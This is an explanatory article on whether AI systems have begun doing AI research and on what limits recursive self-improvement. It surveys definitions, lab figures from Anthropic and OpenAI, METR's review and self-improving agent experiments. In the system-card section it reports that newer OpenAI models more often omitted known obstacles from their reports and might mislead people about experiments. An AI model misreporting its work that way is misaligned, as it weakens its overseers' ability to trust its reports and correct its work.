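# Has AI begun to do AI research, and what would limit early recursive self-improvement?

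## What would count as AI doing AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of designing, training and testing new AI models. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now hand a growing part of it to their existing models. They mostly use agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The most discussed possibility is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which one improvement to an AI system makes the next easier to produce. People use the term for very different things, from an engineer whose AI assistant writes some of the code to an AI system that designs its own successor without human involvement. Whether RSI has begun depends a good deal on which of these a speaker means and on which parts of the work AI has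 taken over.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Work on one starts with ideas, such as a different arrangement of the network, a better mix of training text or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic. A company has more ideas than it can test at full size, so researchers first try them on small models or in short runs. The computation used for these trial runs is called experimental compute. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the daily work as adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing what the models produce. AI can suggest ideas, and it can also write the code for a trial run, start it, monitor it and report the result.

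The ideas that survive go into the main training run, and the computation used for that run is called training compute. The run starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. AI can write or filter some of those documents, make the training program faster, and find the fault when a run crashes.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training method adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Each task is part of an environment, which also includes tools, a starting state and a grader. The grader is a program, another model or a person that scores the attempt. A programming environment might contain software with a known bug, a terminal where the model can run commands, and a grader made up of tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. AI can build environments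 like this one, and an AI model can do the grading where no mechanical test exists.

Staff then evaluate the new model on benchmarks and their own tasks, look at where it fails, and use what they learn in the next round of ideas. AI can write test questions, mark answers, sort the failures and run the model's trials unattended. Running a finished model, including as an agent that does research, takes inference compute. An agent that tests a new training method uses inference compute to plan and write code, and experimental compute for the trial runs it starts.

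AI does more of the work in some of these steps than in others. The team behind *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, rated AI's autonomy in each of its own development tasks on a scale of one to five. Experimentation and deployment engineering got a four, meaning that AI planned, carried out and repeated the work within objectives that people had set. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm got a two, meaning that AI followed procedures that people had specified. Most other tasks got a three, with people approving the decisions that mattered. These are one team's judgements of its own project, but Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a similar pattern. It says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in choosing what to aim for.

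### Four claims that people run together

A small, useful example is a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The company warns against treating these figures as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program had.

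At least four different claims could attach to an agent like this.

**AI helps researchers.** For example, an engineer asks an AI agent why a training program is slow, tries two of its suggestions and keeps one, saving an afternoon. The usual measure of this help is uplift, the ratio of the work a person gets done with AI to the work they get done without it. Hardly anyone denies that there is some uplift, but people disagree about how much. Even a large uplift may not bring better models sooner, because the time saved may be on tasks that weren't delaying them.

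**AI completes research tasks alone.** Here the agent runs the whole loop overnight without an engineer. Anthropic's test is direct evidence for this, though the agent worked alone only after people had chosen the program, the goal and the checks. They also chose a problem that gives a quick and meaningful score, which much research does not. Someone still has to make sure that the agent has not dropped part of the computation that the checks do not cover.

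**The improved AI is better at producing the next improvement.** Suppose the company uses the faster program to train a successor for longer on the same chips. The claim holds only if the successor finds speed-ups in fresh training programs that its predecessor would have missed with the same time and computing budget, and if it owes that advantage to the predecessor's work. The rise from three times to 52 times shows that newer Claude models do the exercise far better, but it does not establish the claim, because the gain may come as much from extra compute, new data and another year of human research as from anything an older Claude contributed.

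Much of the technical literature puts the boundary of RSI at this claim. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines RSI by whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces the next one. Showing this requires a control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the world, proposes letting the improver revise itself twice on equal budgets, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The version produced with the knowledge should outperform both the other version and the original improver.

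A system can make steady gains and still fail such a test. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote and repaired control programs for a simulated robot. Repairing an earlier program generally worked better than writing a new one, and most of the advantage came from having the earlier program to build on. The model kept the same weights, prompts and tools throughout, so the robot's skills improved but the model got no better at improving them.

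**Progress speeds up without more outside inputs.** This test holds the number of researchers and chips constant while the agents keep working. If the agents make training 20 percent faster in one year, 25 percent in the next and 32 percent in the year after, earlier progress is speeding up later progress. If the gains are 20, 12 and 7 percent, progress is slowing. This can happen even if each agent is a better programmer than the last, because the remaining savings are harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

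However skilled AI is at one part of research, speeding up that part alone has a limited effect on the overall pace. If running the training program takes a fifth of each research cycle, and planning, reviewing and waiting take the rest, then running it 52 times faster shortens the cycle by a little under 20 percent. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic says it has already seen this effect, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Faster overall progress also wouldn't prove that AI is responsible if companies were buying more chips and hiring more people over the same period.

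### Good, Yudkowsky and the original argument

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

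Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 onwards and may have coined it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he reserved it for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. Under that usage, a system that found a faster training program would qualify only if it also became better at finding such programs. According to Transformer, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it published in 2023, referred to the same thing, an AI that improves itself and so becomes capable of further improvements.

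Good's argument goes directly from a machine that can do the research to an intelligence explosion, and it depends heavily on that step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that the conclusion does not follow if ideas become harder to find or if another part of the process slows the loop. Progress could then slow each year even if a machine did all the research.

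*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation, including agents, people, automated graders and computers. The argument does not need a single program that rewrites its own code, as fiction tends to picture it. On this reading, the gains of one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, which more AI participation does not show by itself.

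### The definitions of 2026

In its essay, Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company writes. It considers the likely course to be a future in which AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. Efficiency gains would compound in that future, but it would not meet the essay's definition.

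A group of economists led by Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the term used so inconsistently that they built their analysis around other terms. They think most technologies have feedback loops, in which today's output becomes tomorrow's input, and that AI has had them for a long time. They call R&D "automatable" once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not a company has replaced anybody. An intelligence explosion, taken literally, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They care most about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

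This test concerns acceleration (how strongly one round of results feeds the next), while Anthropic's concerns automation (who does the work). A system could pass either one and fail the other. An AI might design its successors without human help but deliver smaller gains each time. Or a fixed number of human researchers might stay in charge while AI help became valuable enough to keep progress accelerating.

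*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint of 10 September 2026, sets out five stages of AI self-improvement instead of a single threshold. It was written by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, and has not been peer reviewed. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises the stages. In the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. In the second, it chooses how to improve itself. In the third, it works out what new information or experience it needs. In the fourth, as far as CNA's summary allows the stages to be separated, it adapts to changes after its release. In the fifth, it persistently refines the methods by which AI improves. The improvements must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of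 its answers does not qualify for any stage.

Anthropic's speed-up test would probably reach the second rung, since Claude chooses its own methods, but only if the company kept the faster program and used it to train later models. Bai and colleagues place their robot work on the lowest three rungs and do not claim the top one. The ladder is better for describing how much an AI decides for itself than for telling whether the results compound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) offers a scale for judging compounding, which grades the evidence separately from autonomy. Its highest grade requires a controlled demonstration that the revised improver does better in later learning.

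### Has it begun?

AI began doing AI research years ago under the loosest definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Anthropic says that AI has not yet met the company's own definition. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the answer is a qualified yes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that AI systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes improvement that reliably accelerates. The five-level ladder doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the ladder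 describes a gradual handover, and that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

So some of the disagreement is about definitions, but a good part of it is about the facts or how to interpret them, and three views remain on those questions.

One view is that AI-driven AI research has begun. Its supporters rely mainly on what AI companies report about themselves. The Los Angeles Times, for example, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. *RSI Is the New AGI* records that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in present systems. Supporters of this view hold that AI already does real research work and that its share is rising fast. They do not need to claim that research is fully automated.

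Others hold that AI has not begun to do AI research, because people still do the parts that make the work research. Der Spiegel (2026) reported two reasons for this view: people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and they still have to check what it produces. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, went further, telling Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He said a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He also noted that more modest self-improving programs have existed for decades.

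The remaining view is that AI's feedback into AI research is real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues reach this view through a rough calculation from the uplift that AI engineers report. They doubt that the effect is yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. But they also find that the feedback has been strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

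## The case that it has begun, from the laboratories' own figures

People who think that AI-driven AI research has begun start from a view of how the field advances. Anthropic concedes that people still choose which problems to work on, and that a critic could call this the most important part. It answers that breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this work. On this view, if AI does most of the fixing and retrying, it already does most of the work that advances AI, even if people choose the problems.

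The argument doesn't require AI to acquire "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth asking and which results to trust. Anthropic argues that even without it, an engineer who spends nearly all her time on direction and hands everything else to Claude steers far more work than before, and that the gains compound. The company also suspects that models will eventually pick up taste, as they did with explaining jokes, and its own test of research decisions shows newer models improving.

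Whether the argument works depends on how much of the work AI really does, and most of the numbers come from the companies themselves.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. The figure doesn't account for what the code does. It also isn't limited to AI research, since the codebase appears to include the software behind the claude.ai website.

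The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity over quality. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that code, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Claude's true share is above 80 percent, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months, so people may well write less than they used to. But only a small part of Claude's code can be replacing what people wrote before, and the rest must be additional.

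Some of this extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But this was maintenance, which doesn't necessarily bring the next model sooner.

To measure quality, Anthropic reports a success rate for Claude Code sessions. A separate Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and finished in about two hours what Anthropic says would normally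 take two or three days. This example supports the case well because such debugging is an ordinary part of AI research. The success rate is weaker evidence, because the model judging the sessions is from the same family as the agent, and a user who misses a mistake won't correct it.

The exercise in which Claude speeds up the program that trains a small model avoids that problem, because the program is timed and fixed checks test whether it still works. This is the cleanest of Anthropic's measurements, but also the narrowest. The company calls the 52-fold speed-up "superhuman", but applies the word only to optimising steps inside a clearly defined experiment.

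Anthropic has also tried something closer to a whole project. It gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, which is a serious limitation because those are the models whose improvement would feed back into research.

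In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1 percent in February. Of all the company's figures, this one comes closest to the claim that AI drives the research, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Leading is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own role. If the rater defined leading loosely, ordinary assistance would produce a high share. The rise is more trustworthy than the 26 percent figure itself, provided that the rater and its standard stayed the same throughout.

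### An outside look at Anthropic's pace

AI could do a large share of the work without changing how fast models improve. METR examined the pace directly, from inside Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 percent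 of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Taken at face value, this means that the use of AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of the 90 percent increase in pace, and everything else accounts for about 20.

This is probably the best evidence that supporters have, because an outside group reached the conclusion after seeing internal data. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, based on her colleagues' report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in his newsletter thezvi.

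There are still good reasons for caution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but readers are left relying on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

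METR's account suggests that AI leads less of the work than the 26 percent figure might imply. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced plans for a system with the capabilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

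OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements, but its evidence is quite varied. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute by then. Researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

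The help channel is small but persuasive evidence that agents have taken over some troubleshooting, though that is a long way from directing research. Researchers have no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless the agents solve their problems, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone rating the agents' work.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This need for help is consistent with the word "intern", but less so with the part of the definition about tasks lasting a few days.

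OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This suggests that researchers rarely ask agents for plans. It does not prove that agents had little influence on plans, because OpenAI measured the amount of text agents produced, and an important decision can be short.

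### The November success rates

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely by type of task, but for supporters of the case this table may be the most important thing OpenAI has published. The tasks come from researchers' daily work, so they include the vague instructions and awkward software that benchmarks tend to leave out. The rates improved over seven months, with a larger relative increase on the longer tasks.

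The main difficulty is that nobody held the set of tasks fixed. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers learned which jobs agents handle well and sent them more of those, the completion rate would rise even if the models had not improved. In September, OpenAI also described a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks. If the work within each time band became harder, the rate could understate the real improvement. Giving each new model the same sample of old tasks would separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks.

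The length of task that agents can handle also depends on the success rate required. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam asked how long a task can be before agents fall below 80 percent success. For OpenAI he got about 16 minutes, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He got about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, but that chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

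Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46 percent can both be true. Agents may finish nearly half of the tasks that take a person a whole morning and still be dependable only on very short ones. Which figure matters more depends on how much trouble a failure causes. If a researcher can start ten attempts and quickly see which ones worked, a 46 percent success rate is very useful. If each attempt takes an hour to check, it may save little time. That rate is even less useful when an agent works alone on a chain of tasks. If each of four steps succeeds 46 percent of the time and failures are independent, the agent would complete the chain less than 5 percent of the time.

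### Who had the ideas

OpenAI has also said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of serving those models by 20 percent, the company said in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

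Cheaper serving could plausibly feed back into AI research, because the same chips can now run more copies of a model, and some of those copies can be agents doing research. But OpenAI says only that Sol "helped", so it is hard to tell whether Sol found the savings or coded changes that engineers had already planned.

For its November report, OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae reported that the answers differed by team and by model.

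The researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they identified as central, although models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and post-training (the training that follows pretraining) credited people with every idea they named.

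Supporters of the case can fairly point out that, within a few months, some researchers went from crediting AI with none of the central ideas to crediting it with part of a few. In the example of the suggested change, the idea didn't work until somebody modified it, which makes it hard to credit to one author. Much human research happens the same way, between colleagues.

However, these are recollections from a few people at one company. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, or find it exciting to share credit with an AI. Codex may also have suggested something a colleague would have thought of a week later. To find out how much the ideas mattered, OpenAI would have to train comparable models with and without each one, which is expensive at full size.

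A pretraining specialist on OpenAI's staff told the company that he thought he was better than its agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would stay true for long. The Russian technology site iXBT quotes him in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Other staff complained that the agents still lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review.

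### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside it, did not reach High.

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a High level and a more serious Critical one. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High if its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, was like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical meant fully automated AI R&D, or an equivalent acceleration. Under that wording, a model could reach High by helping human researchers enough, without ever choosing a research question itself.

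An internal poll at OpenAI came close to measuring whether the company has passed that mark. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The sample was small and the researchers were judging their own employer's model, but they were nearly unanimous.

The system card relies on five tests, which OpenAI divides into an initial and a secondary stage. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the descriptions in his newsletter thezvi. The initial stage has two tests:

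- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of OpenAI experiments that failed, and asks it to find the cause.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program, called a kernel, that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version while producing the same output.

The secondary stage has three:

- NanoGPT measures whether the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
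- PostTrainBench Lite asks the model to improve an already trained language model at a given task through further training, on a fixed budget of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised has the model build a machine-learning system from competition data. OpenAI scores the predictions on examples that the model has not seen and ranks them against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz called the NanoGPT result a huge jump. The test closely resembles Anthropic's training exercise, so two companies have now found their models improving rapidly at making small training programs faster. He also wished OpenAI had been more curious about where scores had fallen. He thought the tests do not give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined with what staff learn from using the model.

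PostTrainBench Lite is especially relevant because it tests whether one AI model can improve another. The debugging test is also realistic, since it uses failed experiments from OpenAI's own research. But in all five tests, OpenAI supplies the problem and a way to check the answer. The results support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete demanding research tasks, but they do not measure whether it would have picked a worthwhile task or noticed that the assigned one was pointless.

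In the same system card, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who supervises many agents depends on their reports, and an agent that doesn't mention a failed check can waste more time than it saves. OpenAI acknowledges the worse possibility that a model gives misleading accounts of experiments that later decisions depend on.

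### From doing the work to driving the research

Supporters infer from these figures that because AI does much of the work, it drives the research. In October 2026, the research institute RAND published a review, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that makes this inference look uncertain. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) accept that AI is automating significant parts of AI research, and that several companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But they find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and they consider it unclear how much AI accelerates the research.

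They trace this partly to missing information. The industry does not systematically report what share of research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

The gaps matter because figures for code and completed tasks would look much the same at two companies where AI plays very different roles. Suppose that AI runs nine out of ten experiments at both. At the first, people choose all the experiments, and the improvements in the next model come from the one in ten that people run by hand. At the second, AI directs most of the experimental compute and finds the changes that make the next model better. It would be reasonable to say that AI is driving the research only at the second company.

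Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to fill the first gap with the 26 percent index and the success rates, though each company uses its own definitions. OpenAI's interviews about ideas begin to address the last gap. Both companies have disclosed much less useful information about compute. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays measures how long agents run, but an agent can run all night on experiments that a person designed. The most useful disclosure would be a list of the changes that improved one released model, with how much each contributed, who or what proposed it, and who decided to keep it.

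Supporters reply, reasonably, that RAND's standard is too strict. A junior researcher who carries out a plan on a topic chosen by a professor is still doing research. Agents that find the cause of a crashed training run, or design a series of experiments to answer a question, do at least as much. By that definition, the companies' figures make a strong case that AI has begun to do AI research. Whether AI drives the research is a separate question. The most direct evidence on it still comes from OpenAI's researchers, who said of their own models that nearly all the main ideas came from people.

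## Published cases of one AI system improving another

Companies publish figures on how much work agents do in their research, but outsiders seldom see what an agent changed or how anyone checked it. Published experiments give much more detail. In several of them, an AI system has improved a training program, another model or another agent's code, and the researchers explain what the system could change, who set the goal and how they scored the result.

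All of these experiments report gains, but few of them test whether the improved system was also a better improver than its predecessor.

### How to test an improver

Suppose agent A rewrites its own code to produce agent B, which scores higher on programming tasks. To test whether B is also better at improving other agents, researchers could give A and B each a copy of the same third agent and an equal budget to improve it. B passes if its version reliably does better on tasks that neither A nor B had seen.

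The budget has to cover both the inference compute that A and B use and the experimental compute for their trial runs. Otherwise B could win by trying more rewrites. A and B also need to start from the same agent, because the first improvements to an agent are usually the easiest. If B started from a more polished agent than A did, it could be the better improver and still improve its agent less. A and B each need several runs, since one lucky rewrite can decide the outcome of a single run.

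A pass would establish only one turn of the loop, and later generations would have to go on passing for progress to keep accelerating.

### Speeding up the training program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by trial and error. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and adds the best correct ones to a database, which it draws on in later rounds.

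In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in Gemini 23 percent faster by finding a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Alexander Novikov, of the AlphaEvolve team, told VentureBeat that the 1 percent saving was across the entire training process.

Amdahl's law relates the two figures. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster finishes in about 81 percent of the time. If that cut total training time by only 1 percent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 percent of the total, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that much.

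These are Google's own figures, but the gain held up in real use, which is a harder test than most benchmarks. Saving one percent of Gemini's training is also worth a lot of money. A company with less optimized code may gain more. Klarna, for example, doubled the training speed of a transformer model with AlphaEvolve, according to daily.dev's summary of a later DeepMind post.

None of this shows that AlphaEvolve became better at making improvements. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve changed the kernel while its own search procedure stayed fixed. The faster kernel could still improve AlphaEvolve indirectly, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes and Google could spend the saved time training the next Gemini for longer. But 1 percent more training is unlikely to make Gemini noticeably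 better at programming, and Google's figures don't show that it did.

### Rewriting the agent's code

An agent consists of a language model and code that controls its tools, memory and search for solutions. Changing this code is much cheaper than training a new model, so several research groups have let agents rewrite it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is partly named after a 2003 proposal by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would change its own code once it had proved the change would help. Such proofs are too hard to find in practice, so the newer system runs tests instead. It starts with one coding agent. A fixed procedure uses the agent's code and past results to write an instruction about what to improve. The agent edits its own code, the system tests the new version on programming tasks, and successful versions go into an archive as starting points for further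 changes. People chose the tasks and designed the fixed procedure, and the underlying language model never changed.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 14 to 31 percent on a full programming benchmark, most of which it had not seen during the process. The benchmark didn't test whether the agent had also become better at improving agents. Its designers assumed it had, which is plausible because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

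Some of the same researchers later tested it on a successor system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part of the agent that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into a single program, and let the agent edit both. They compared it with a version whose improving part stayed frozen, running each version five times for 100 rounds. The editable version reached a median score of 0.71 at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, while the frozen one stayed at zero. On designing goals for a simulated robot, the editable version scored 0.37 and the frozen one 0.21.

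Zhang and colleagues also tested improvers in an unfamiliar field. They froze improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, then gave them 50 rounds to build agents that grade Olympiad mathematics. The original improver made little or no progress. The evolved ones did significantly better, and nearly all of the benefit came from their improving part rather than their task-solving part.

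This is the closest any of these experiments comes to passing. However, the first agent was easy to improve on, because the researchers had deliberately made it very simple, and it scored zero on the paper task because its answers were in the wrong format. The comparison also used equal numbers of rounds but not necessarily equal compute, since an improver with more elaborate code can use more compute in each round. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

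The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. One agent, the rewriter, edited the code of a simpler research agent. The research agent then worked on tasks in machine learning, optimisation and agent design, with a fixed amount of money for each task. The research agent could see a public score as it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if the rewrite raised a hidden score on separate data. Weco's staff set the tasks, the scoring and the rule for keeping rewrites. The rewriter used Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agent used Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

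Over eight days, the rewriter made 99 proposals. Seven of them raised the hidden score, together taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. The original research agent always built on its best solution so far, whereas the final one switches between five strategies so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea. The final agent also no longer puts the full history of its work into every prompt, which leaves more money for further attempts.

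The gains carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Agent built by Weco's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

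Weco's staff had spent two years developing the agent in the last column. The final agent clearly beats it on ALE-Bench, but the two are about level on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, given the margin of error. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three runs per agent. The staff's agent did the rewriting, so the eight days of AI work built on the two years of human work rather than replacing them.

Some of the gains may shrink as models improve. When the researchers switched to Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, the final agent's score on MLE-Bench was within the margin of error of the starting agent's. Better code may partly make up for weaknesses that a stronger model doesn't have.

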